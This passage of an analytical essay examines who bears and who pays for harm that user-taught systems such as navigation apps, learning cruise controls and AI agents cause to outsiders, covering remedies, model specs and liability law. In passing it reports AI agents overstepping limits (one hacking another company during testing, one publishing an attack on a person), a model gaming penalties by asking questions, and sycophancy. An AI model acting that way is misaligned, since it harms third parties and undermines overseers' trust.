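Residents can ask an app's maker to stop sending traffic down their street, but the maker may not answer. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* reports that a French mayor's office tried to contact some of the makers without success. One complaint was that Waze uses its own road classification, which doesn't distinguish ordinary streets from those that lead to schools and hospitals.

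*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) explains why even a well-meaning company might mishandle harm spread thinly over many people. It separates the provider's utility, which is the value a company extracts from a system, from social utility, which is the system's value to people and their environment. Waze is free for drivers because retailers pay to appear on the map, so its owner gains when more people use it. The owner gains nothing from keeping a street quiet, even though that adds to social utility.

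A company that wanted to maximise both its own benefit and social utility would have to rely on its own estimate of social utility. It might misjudge what its users need, or leave out people who don't use the product. Kulynych and colleagues define the externality as the difference in true social utility between the system the company builds and the one it would build if it knew the true social utility function. For a class of smooth utility functions, the loss from a small error in the estimate grows roughly with the square of the error, as it did in the earlier model of drivers who give others too little weight. A company may also lack the money or the incentive to account for every street.

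One proposed remedy is protective optimization technologies, tools that let affected people change what a system does without the company's help. These people know better than the company what is hurting them. The tools leave the system's goal alone and change the conditions it responds to, so that it does less harm while pursuing that goal.

Kulynych and colleagues use the example of Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City. Leonia had closed its roads to non-local drivers to keep Waze traffic out, but the closure turned out to be illegal. The researchers instead calculated where the town could slow its roads, for instance with speed bumps or traffic lights, so that driving through it would no longer save time. They represented Leonia as 251 junctions joined by 661 road segments, and used a program to find the shortest total length of road the town would need to slow.

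A trip through Leonia normally took four minutes. Assuming Waze sent drivers through town whenever the highway took longer, it would do so once highway traffic fell below about 31 mph. If the town could add up to 25% to the travel time on selected segments, that threshold would drop to 26 mph. Adding up to 75% would lower it to 19 mph. In Lieusaint, a larger French town, adding up to 75% would lower the threshold from 16 mph to 10 mph.

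This protection also slows residents' own trips, and the extra delay was greater in Lieusaint than in Leonia. If the highway comes to a standstill, drivers will cut through anyway. The main weakness is that the cars may go through the next town instead. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that people with more knowledge and money could use such tools most effectively. For example, a rich suburb could hire engineers to push its traffic into a poorer one.

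Some residents have reported crashes that never happened so that Waze would send drivers elsewhere. Waze has begun to fight this, according to WVTF. The false reports make these residents users in a sense, because their input now changes the system. They resemble the people who taught Tay to insult strangers, although they are trying to prevent harm to themselves. But false reports also mislead drivers who have done nothing wrong, and other residents can file them too.

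Governments seem to have more success than residents. In the news stories that Schade and colleagues collected, 19 of the 26 measures that governments tried, such as closing streets or banning turns, had worked, compared with one of the six that residents tried. The numbers are small, and each newspaper used its own definition of success. Still, a council can legally change a road, while a resident usually has to persuade the council or the company that runs the app.

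### What other people's data reveals

Users can also affect outsiders through the information they disclose. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, gives the example of an advertiser that profiles someone as a male sports enthusiast because he often visits websites about cars and football. A company can make a similar guess about a person who has told it nothing if it knows something else about her, such as where she lives.

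Suppose the users of a budgeting app give it access to their spending records. The app learns that 6% of its users in one district miss a loan payment each year, compared with 4% elsewhere. Its maker sells this finding to a lender, which charges every borrower in the district an extra $20 a year. If 50,000 of those borrowers have never used the app, together they pay an extra $1 million a year. Few will find out why their loans cost more, and none loses enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

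A user who dislikes this can't protect her neighbours by withdrawing her own data. If the app has 1,000 users in the district, its 6% estimate is accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points, and one person's withdrawal changes it by less than 0.1. Her neighbours can't protect themselves by avoiding the app either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the phrase "the externality of inference" in discussing the economics of data. It also distinguishes information a system collects from information it infers, and argues that traditional data governance deals only with what is collected.

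Consent doesn't solve the problem, because the people who agree to share their data are not the ones harmed. Zuiderveen Borgesius doubts that consent works well even for users, many of whom click "I agree" on anything a website shows them. He thinks the law should also protect people regardless of what they have agreed to. That approach suits outsiders better. A ban on using a person's district to set loan prices, for example, would protect borrowers who had never heard of the app. It would also stop the lender from offering lower prices in districts where fewer people miss payments, so some borrowers would pay more.

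Kulynych and colleagues tried an outside intervention on a lending model too. They trained the model on German loan records and found that it wrongly refused some applicants with little money in the bank. They then simulated volunteers who took out and repaid loans chosen to correct the error when the bank retrained its model. Ten such loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced the wrong refusals by nine. The loans also led the model to approve more people who would not repay, which moved some of the harm to the bank. Real volunteers would need money, suitable backgrounds and a good idea of how the bank's model worked.

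### Remedies for harm that nobody can trace

Courts could accept statistical proof and make damages proportional to the probability of causation. If each of the 40 or so pedestrians lost $100,000, the maker would pay each about $9,100, for a total of $365,000, equal to the average cost of the injuries that the learned change added. Under the usual rule, which is much cruder, the maker would pay nothing if the change raised the risk to 1.9 in 100 million, but at 2.1 it could owe damages for all 77 injuries, although the change had caused only 40.

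California's Supreme Court accepted a related idea in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff could not identify which company had made the drug her mother took during pregnancy, and the court allowed damages in proportion to each manufacturer's share of the market. The pedestrians, by contrast, can't show that the learned change played any part in their injuries. The main objection to proportional liability is that it pays nobody the right amount. The three or four people injured by the change get 9% of their losses, and the other 36 or so get money for injuries it didn't cause. The payments also depend heavily on the estimate of risk. If the risk had actually risen to only 1.05 in 100 million, the correct share would be about 5%.

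A collective action lets many people sue together and share the cost, which makes small losses like the $20 loan charge worth pursuing. But combining 40 claims that each have a 9% chance of being valid doesn't make any of them more likely than not to be valid. The group would still need a court willing to award damages for the total harm, and it would have to find its members. Residents of a street full of diverted cars know one another and can see the traffic, but the injured pedestrians live in different cities and have no reason to think their accidents are connected.

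A tax can be charged without establishing who caused which injury. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that taxes on AI could discourage harmful activity, compensate the people it harms and fund oversight. In the car example, a tax equal to the expected harm would be about 37 cents per car per year. If drivers valued the shorter gaps at more than that, the maker would pay the tax and leave the cars as they were, even if pedestrians have a right not to be endangered.

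The main objection to a tax is that the harm is hard to measure. Faivre and Cen note that a data centre's electricity use is easy to tax because the utility company already meters it. Nobody meters the danger from a car's learned habits. A flat tax on every learning car would be simple, but it would charge the same for cautious and aggressive cars and give makers no reason to make them drive less aggressively. Faivre and Cen also think that privacy loss and discrimination may be unsuitable for taxation, which would rule out a tax in the case of the loan charge.

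Taxing the wrong activity can even increase the harm. Reason's *The War on Waze* discusses congestion pricing, a toll that varies with traffic, as one way to keep main roads moving so that apps send fewer drivers through neighbourhoods. It acknowledges the objection that a toll on the main road could push drivers onto residential streets, but gives reasons to expect otherwise.

Public monitoring could provide the data that the other remedies need. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that cities compare their actual traffic with a simulation in which nobody uses navigation apps. If the comparison showed extra traffic near schools or hospitals, the city could ask the app companies to reduce it. Metz would go further and require navigation providers to hold a licence, which could oblige them to exchange information with road authorities.

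A regulator could assess the learning cars without waiting 11 years for injuries to accumulate. A million cars record so many following distances in a day that even a small change in the average would show up almost at once, and the regulator could then estimate the effect on stopping. It would need the makers' logs and a comparison group of untrained cars.

The main objection to monitoring is that official figures can be wrong for years before anyone notices. The Department for Transport's *Minor road traffic estimates review* explains that the department counts minor-road traffic at the same sample of places every year, so errors build up until a larger survey corrects them once a decade. In this case the correction was badly wrong. According to Metz, the original sample had implied growth of 6%, and the larger survey raised this to 26% before the department settled on about 10%. By then,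 The Independent reports, the inflated figures had helped to justify schemes that restrict through traffic on residential streets.

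## Limits on what users can teach

Taxes, lawsuits and monitoring apply after a system has learned something harmful. A maker can also restrict what its system learns, or how far the system can act on it.

### A fixed range

The simplest restriction is a hard limit. The system adapts freely within bounds that the maker sets, and its software overrides anything beyond them. For example, a cruise control may be built not to learn a gap below some minimum. In the earlier model, the user's benefit is 6a − 0.5a² and other people lose 2a. A user who ignores other people teaches the system a = 6, for a net gain of 6, whereas the best value is a = 4, for a net gain of 8. A maximum of 5 would raise the net gain from 6 to 7.5 and would not affect a considerate user who teaches a = 4.

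A maximum can also be too strict. For the inconsiderate user, a maximum of a = 2 gives a net gain of 6, the same as with no maximum, and a lower one is worse than none. But any maximum between 2 and 6 is an improvement, so the maker needs only a rough idea of the right value.

Hard limits work even if nobody understands how the system learns, but they only work on things that can be measured. Suppose an agent's owner wants a refund from a builder, and the agent has learned that pressure gets results. The agent's maker limits it to three emails a week to anyone who hasn't replied. The agent can stay within that limit and make each email nastier, because the limit doesn't measure how unpleasant the emails are to receive. Composer, Cursor's coding model, found a similar gap when it learned to ask questions to avoid penalties for bad code.

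### Subtracting other people's losses

A maker can instead put other people's losses into the objective, which gives the system a reason to hold back across its whole range. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, tried this with reinforcement learning agents in simulated grid worlds. An ordinary agent maximises its own rewards, r₁. Theirs also receives something when it finishes its task:

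r(s, a, s′) = α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·V(s′)

Here *a* is an action that takes the agent from state *s* to its final state s′. V(s′) is how well someone else can expect to do after the agent leaves the world in state s′. The agent doesn't know who will come next or what they will want, so the sum runs over several possible functions V, each weighted by its probability P(V). The factor γ discounts later rewards. Before the final step, the agent gets only α₁·r₁. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the weights on the agent's own reward and on other people's, respectively. When α₁ = 1, α₂ has the same role as *w* in the earlier model, except that the maker chooses it instead of the user.

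In one experiment, two agents act at the same time, and the learning agent receives a share α₂ of the other's reward throughout. Each agent has to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box and leave. The rewards are negative because every step subtracts a point.

| Weight α₂ on the other agent | Learning agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
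| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A learning agent with no concern for the other agent walks off with the key, so the other agent can't make its box. If the learning agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and saves the other agent 90. It therefore returns the key once α₂, the weight it gives the other agent's points, exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ exceeds 1, it waits for the other agent to finish first, losing 8 points and saving the other agent 8. A tiny weight was enough to prevent most of the harm because the learning agent lost only 1 point by returning the key.

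Giving other people too much weight also causes problems. In another of their examples, three agents are walking to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden owned by one of them, who loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. If the learning agent gives the gardener no weight, it walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes around. With a weight of 10 it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path. Few people would buy a machine that spent their money protecting strangers' property, and Russell's Somalia problem raises much the same difficulty.

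Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the agent's starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving people worse off than it found them but gains nothing for leaving them better off. This version probably suits a commercial product better, since buyers will more readily accept a car that avoids endangering strangers than one that runs errands for strangers.

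The hard part is finding V. In the grid worlds, the researchers had set the other agents' tasks and rewards, so they could work out how well each agent could expect to do. They acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of getting realistic value functions, and suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. An agent might also put off finishing a task to avoid the final penalty, although they prove that it will finish if it loses reward at every step, future rewards count in full and it has a reliable way to finish.

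Other researchers avoid the question of what people want by penalising change itself. The method in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) penalises an agent for altering its own ability to pursue other goals. This needs no information about anyone else, but it can miss harm to people that doesn't affect what the agent can do later, such as a car frightening a cyclist. The paper warns against relying blindly on even a well-tested penalty, and warns that developers may cut corners on safety if the penalty makes their product perform worse. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but see important unsolved problems.

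A penalty can also count the same harm twice if the system learns from considerate users. A user who gives full weight to other people's losses already teaches the system a = 4. If the maker then subtracts 2a for those losses, the system settles at 2, and the net gain falls from 8 to 6, no better than with a selfish user and no penalty. A maximum of 4 would not have changed this user's system. To avoid double counting, the maker would have to separate what users want for themselves from their concern for others, which isn't possible with a thumbs-up button.

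### Asking people who aren't users

People who receive an agent's emails could rate them, which could supply some of the missing information about losses. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that makers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, when choosing who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it.

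Even choosing who should rate the advice is difficult. The man's sister is the obvious person to rate the advice he gets about her, but showing her the chat would violate his privacy. A maker could ask independent raters to judge the advice with her interests in mind, much as the Reddit readers in Cheng's study judged strangers' quarrels. But these raters would know only what her brother wrote about her, and they wouldn't bear the consequences of misjudging her.

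The rule for combining feedback can matter as much as the feedback. Suppose an email agent can write in a blunt or a gentle style. Ninety users each gain 1 from the blunt style, and ten recipients each lose 5. A vote favours the blunt style by 90 to 10, and so does adding up gains and losses, by 90 to 50. If each recipient loses 20 instead, the sum favours the gentle style by 200 to 90, but the vote doesn't change, because it doesn't measure the size of gains or losses. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would choose the gentle style in both cases, even if the recipients' loss were trivial.

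*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that an agent's sensitivity to side effects depends on how its developers combine feedback signals. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work, including proofs that some ways of training on human feedback lack properties one would want in a fair method of combining opinions.

If a maker counted every rating equally, users' ratings would far outnumber those of outsiders, because users see far more of the system's output. The maker would have to give outsiders' ratings extra weight, and people would then have a reason to pose as outsiders. For example, a firm that owes money to many people might pose as an injured recipient and submit ratings to make agents' payment reminders gentler.

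Outsiders can comment on general rules more easily than on individual replies, because they do not need to see private chats. OpenAI publishes the rules for its models' behaviour partly so that the public can criticise them, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company has made many changes in response. However, the people most likely to comment already follow AI closely.

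### Testing each version and going back

A maker can also let the system learn, test the result and restore an earlier version if something has gone wrong. Cursor and OpenAI both do this with their shared models. But the tests have to measure effects on outsiders, and OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update it later withdrew did not even measure sycophancy.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. Suppose a maker accepts any update that scores at least 99% of its predecessor's score on a test of consideration for others. After 50 updates that each just pass, the system's score would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the original. On Composer's five-hour cycle, that would take just over ten days. Comparing every version with the original as well would catch the decline.

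Per-user adaptation is harder to test because there is no single version to check. An assistant with a million users' memories is in effect a million assistants, and the maker has tested only the one with an empty memory. The maker could run the same tests with many simulated histories, including those of users who reward bad advice. A random sample of ordinary histories might not be enough, because Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to mistreat 2% of users while its scores on standard tests stayed the same.

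Restoring an earlier version also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Google lets anyone report a search suggestion, but the man's sister can't report advice she has never seen. Restoring an old version of his assistant's memory might also delete facts about his allergies along with the judgments about her, unless the maker had kept a dated record of each entry.

### Two sets of written rules

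Makers of language models also write down how they want the models to treat people. OpenAI trains its models to follow its document, the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, compares the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the one from August and explains the five levels of authority a rule can have. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. OpenAI can vary "system" rules, and developers who build on its models can change "developer" rules. A user can override a "user" rule with an explicit instruction. "Guidelines" are the weakest, and context alone can override them.

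The difference between the last two levels matters for taught conduct because an assistant can depart from a guideline on the basis of a user's history, without being asked, but should depart from a user-level rule only if somebody tells it to. OpenAI's March account of the Model Spec gives truthfulness as an example of a user-level rule and says that such rules shouldn't drift unnoticed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, promised that personalisation in ChatGPT would never override anything above a guideline.

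In October OpenAI moved its rule on side effects from root to user level. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) also reports this change. According to 日本時事新聞, the model now needs explicit and specific permission before it causes side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. If a user has spent months approving of harsh emails to his sister, that approval alone would not allow the agent to send a harsher one under this rule, but a direct order might. A standing instruction to respond without asking, like the one Rathbun's operator gave, is explicit but hardly specific.

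Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the move, but reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. He also finds no change to the red lines, which forbid using the models for things like violence, persecution and mass surveillance. Most of what the man might do to his sister is much less severe than these.

OpenAI has also added a value it calls care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as attending to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects and following social and professional norms. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision.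 The warning might spare the recipient the email if it makes the user think again, but the user can still choose to send it.

OpenAI's goal as a company is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It reasons that if it trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

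Anthropic gives its model more discretion. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, mostly concerning catastrophes, and otherwise asks Claude to weigh costs against benefits. The factors include how likely and severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and whether they consented. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider people whose instructions it doesn't follow. If Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October update has widened the gap.

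In the earlier model's terms, OpenAI sets outer limits and mostly lets the user supply *w*, while Anthropic tries to give Claude some *w* of its own. If the brother doesn't care about his sister, she is better protected when he uses Claude. But Claude has only his account of the quarrel, so it may be protecting someone who has mistreated him.

### Whether models comply

OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new version of the spec, conflict with it or miss unusual situations, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance improves from one model to the next, though OpenAI acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules.

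Outside researchers have found gaps too. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own published rules, and reported gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Language models judged the answers, so some apparent failures may be judging errors. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) put 12 models in situations where two legitimate principles conflict, and found more than 70,000 cases in which their behaviour diverged significantly. Some of its researchers work at Anthropic, so the study is independent of OpenAI but not of the industry. The divergence suggests that written rules often fail to settle hard cases, such as when a user's wishes conflict with someone else's interests. But neither study reports harm to third parties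 separately in its main results, and both tested models that are now old.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions a more recent failure with a real victim. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that an autonomous agent had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during testing. No user taught the agent to do this, but an agent that breaks into someone else's systems to reach its goal can't be relied on to follow a written rule about side effects.

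### Approving changes before they happen

Regulators of medical devices have had to decide how much a product may change after they approve it. Their decisions affect third parties, because a doctor often uses the device and the patient bears the consequences. Suppose radiologists use a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans and learns from their corrections. If they dismiss doubtful warnings because false alarms irritate them, they may teach it not to flag a patient who is having a stroke.

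The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer significantly changes an approved device, which would make frequent learning impractical. In December 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with its device, and if the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission.

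Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. First, the maker describes the intended changes, including whether they will be the same on every device or adapted to each device's hospital or patients. Second, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the system, test the result and release the update. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

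A plan for the stroke program might allow retraining on new scans, but let hospitals use a new version only if it still catches at least 92% (an invented figure) of the strokes in a fixed set of test cases. Doctors would have confirmed those strokes by other means, so the radiologists' dismissals couldn't lower the standard. A similar test could protect pedestrians from what drivers teach a car.

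Sharkey (2024) argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* that the FDA should go further and shift its emphasis from approval before sale to monitoring afterwards. She says regulators can't design good rules in advance for risks that nobody yet understands well, and compares AI with hydraulic fracturing, whose effects on groundwater and health were very uncertain when it began. For the stroke program, monitoring might find a type of patient missing from the test cases, but only after some patients had been harmed.

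The European Union's AI Act classes software for choosing job applicants and assessing people's credit as high-risk. An applicant is a third party to a hiring tool that learns from recruiters' choices. If the tool ranks graduates of one university highly, recruiters interview and hire more of them, and those hires may reinforce the tool's ranking. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of such feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

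The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes that the maker fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count. A hiring tool could keep adjusting how it weighs work experience if its maker had fixed and documented that adjustment in advance, but learning to score applicants' accents might require a new assessment.

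These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Even then, the rules will not cover most of the systems that harmed or endangered people in the cases described so far. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle legislation, and a general chat assistant or a search engine's suggestions will not usually count as high-risk.

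### The case against tight limits

Limits can remove adaptation that helps other people. Suppose a maker switches off learning and fixes every system at a = 5. The inconsiderate user's system improves, from a net gain of 6 to 7.5, but the considerate user's gets worse, from 8 to 7.5. A maximum of 5 would improve the inconsiderate user's system without making the considerate user's worse. Where only a change in one direction adds danger, as with speed, a maker can therefore stop users from teaching a system to be more dangerous while still letting them teach it to be safer.

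Another objection is that limits let a company decide how its customers should live. OpenAI says it puts as many rules as possible at the weakest level to avoid being paternalistic. In an example from the October version, a user who once asked the assistant to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether he means to make an exception, rather than simply ordering the cake or refusing.

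The cake affects only the user. Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, so a limit that protects a pedestrian from a driver isn't paternalistic. It still matters who defines harm, because people often have good reasons to do things that leave somebody else worse off. A tenant who reports a dangerous boiler costs her landlord money. A system that gave his loss full weight and overlooked her safety might soften her complaint until it had no effect. A rule against publishing anything about a named person might have stopped Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, but it would also stop an agent from posting a truthful review of a dishonest builder.

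Limits also protect people only from harms that somebody foresaw. A minimum gap doesn't stop a car from learning to pass cyclists too closely, and an approved plan includes tests only for the errors its writers thought of. Written examples have the same weakness. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they give a model little help with difficult cases. OpenAI accepts that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters and expects to depend more on models' judgment as models act more independently. Judgment can cover a harm that no rule mentions, but outsiders can't check it in advance as they can check a minimum gap. A model trained on its users' approval may also have learned some of its judgment from those users.

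## Who is liable for taught conduct

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. He gave the example of a robot dog that learns that galloping makes its battery last longer, then gallops into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer didn't program the dog to gallop, and the parents who switched it on may have had no reason to expect it.

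He argues that people deserve blame for an action only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. An operator who runs the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. A learning machine upsets this division because its behaviour depends partly on what happens after the sale.

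Matthias also thought that mistakes are unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error while in use. The manufacturer may be able to prove that its lifts will eventually keep average waiting times to a minimum, but not that a lift won't strand somebody for half an hour on a given day. He didn't expect society to give up such machines, so he concluded that it would have to deal with the gap through its laws and moral practices.

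The robot dog in this argument learned from its battery, not from its owners, but the argument also applies to conduct that users teach. Kia, for example, can't state in its manual what following distance a particular car will have learned by next spring.

### Whether foreseeable risk is enough

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, argues that people can be responsible for harm a machine does even if they don't control it at that moment. It compares the user of an autonomous system to a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk when he decided to drive. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car can't predict when or where it will hit someone, but he knows, or ought to know, that it might.

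The chapter presents the user as the most obvious person to blame. For taught conduct, its reasoning applies more strongly to the maker, who chose the learning method and knows much more about it than the user does. Hyundai had considered the danger by 2019, when it said its system would avoid learning unsafe driving patterns.

The comparison with epilepsy is imperfect, because driving with a known risk of seizures is more dangerous than letting somebody else drive, whereas a car that learns from its owner might drive more safely than the owner would. Choosing the safer of two options isn't obviously blameworthy, even if it sometimes causes harm.

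The chapter accepts that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. The size of that gap depends on how precisely people have to foresee the harm. Anyone can predict that a car that learns to follow closely will sometimes fail to stop in time, but not which pedestrian it will hit. If a very general prediction is enough, almost every harm is foreseeable and the gap nearly disappears.

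Others reply that people create the conditions for the gap. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes the philosopher Deborah Johnson's view that a gap can result only from deliberate decisions, such as releasing a system that its designers can't understand or control. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, objects to calling AI systems autonomous. She argues that harm comes from human conduct and passes through these systems, and that the real difficulty is tracing it when many people contributed. Her account fits a chatbot taught by thousands of strangers better than a car taught by one owner.

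Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but one can exist without the other. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between causing something, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. A company can owe compensation for an accident without deserving blame for it. The law could therefore make somebody pay the injured child's family even if Matthias is right that nobody did anything wrong. Matthias noted that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. According to The Irish Times (2023), he had by then come to think that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

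### Dogs, children and employees

The law already deals with harm done by animals and people trained by someone else. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) describes animal owners, parents and employers as liable for another's conduct even when they are not at fault themselves. The rules vary more than this suggests. English law, for example, generally holds parents liable only if they were careless themselves, while French law is much stricter.

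A dog's keeper usually controls its training, decides where it goes and may have insurance that covers bites. The breeder has little influence after the sale, but the maker of a car that learns from its user wrote the rule by which it learns and may be able to change that rule remotely years later. Comparing the car to a dog therefore supports making the owner pay for harm, but it doesn't support excusing the maker.

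Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of an ordinary domestic animal was strictly liable only if he knew the animal had a dangerous tendency. A car's owner may not know what the car has learned. If the law applied the same rule to car owners, makers would have to show them the following distance the car has learned in a form they could understand.

Parents have more influence than anyone over what a young child learns, but they share it with teachers and friends, and the child also makes his own choices. Parents have more money than the child, though not always enough to pay for a serious injury. One reason for lenience toward parents is that society wants people to raise children, and children can't learn without making mistakes. That reason hardly applies to a cruise control that learns from its driver, because it can work at the factory setting.

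Employers are a closer match for the owners of agents. An employer gives instructions, benefits from the work and can usually pay damages. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even wrongs they had forbidden. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, assigned its work and told it to respond without asking. If treated like an employer, the operator could be liable for the post without having ordered or read it.

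An employer is usually liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and a machine can't commit one. To apply this rule to AI, courts would instead have to ask whether the act would have been wrongful if a person had done it. They would also have to decide who counts as the employer. When many users teach one system, the maker is a better candidate than an ordinary user, because the maker chooses what the system learns from them, approves each version and earns the revenue, while the user does none of these.

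Custers and colleagues identify three grounds for holding someone responsible: fault, the ability to prevent harm, and benefit from the activity. The owner and the maker of a learning car may both meet all three. Custers and colleagues would therefore allow someone who is partly responsible to be held partly liable. An owner who notices his car following too closely might have a duty to report it, even though only the maker could fix it. They also suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove they owed no duty of care. They acknowledge that this could discourage innovation. It could also be harsh on users, who would have to defend themselves against claims about systems they barely understand.

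### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists usually ask which rule would prevent the most harm for the least cost. Suppose the short gaps that each car has learned cause $40 of expected harm a year to people outside it. The maker can prevent $36 of that harm by setting a longer minimum gap, at a cost of $2 per car, including the inconvenience to drivers. The owner can prevent $30 of it by checking and correcting the settings, which takes $15 worth of his time. On these invented figures, liability should fall on the maker, because it can prevent more harm than the owner for less money and has a reason to do so once it has to pay for the harm.

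Pedestrians could in principle pay the maker $2 per car for the longer gap and be much better off, but they would have to find one another, agree on who pays and negotiate with every car company. Unlike a customer, a bystander has no contract with the maker and nothing to withhold.

Making owners liable could also work if they knew the risk, because they would then be willing to pay $2 more for a car with a longer minimum following distance. But few owners are likely to know how much danger their learned settings add, so they may not demand the safer car.

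Which party can more easily prevent harm depends on the precaution. A driver can stay awake at the wheel much more easily than a manufacturer can build a car that never needs a driver. The owner of an OpenClaw agent can take a few minutes to read a post before it goes out, whereas the software's developers don't control the copies that people run. Both parties may therefore have to be liable for the same accident, so that each has a reason to take the precautions that are easiest for them.

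More than a century ago, American courts stopped requiring injured people to have a contract with a manufacturer in order to sue it. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the change to *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a suit against a carmaker. The change made it possible for pedestrians, as well as drivers, to sue.

Sharkey argues that product liability law can still apply to AI that learns from its users. Her main precedent is *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which manufacturers had supplied equipment without the asbestos parts that others later added. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could still have a duty to warn about the dangers of the finished product. She takes the case to support placing liability on the party best able to avoid the harm. A learning cruise control is similar because it can't do what its maker advertises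 until it learns from a driver's example. However, *DeVries* was a maritime case about warnings, and warning the driver may do little to protect a pedestrian.

Once the maker has set the longer gap, $4 of expected harm per car remains. Under a negligence rule, the maker owes nothing because it has taken reasonable care, so pedestrians bear that cost. Under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, the maker pays and can add the $4 to the price. People who value the feature at less than its full cost will then stop buying it.

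The main objection to strict liability is that it can also discourage a safer product. Suppose the same drivers would cause $60 of harm a year without the cruise control, much of it in accidents where nobody could prove they were at fault. The learning car then prevents at least $20 of harm a year, but its maker has to charge for the harm that remains, while drivers without the feature don't pay for all the harm they cause.

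### One pedestrian under three rules

In the earlier calculation, the car had learned from its owner to follow 0.8 seconds behind the car in front, and it hit a pedestrian at about 14 mph after the car in front swerved. Suppose the factory setting was 1.5 seconds, at which the car would have stopped in time, and the pedestrian's losses come to $300,000.

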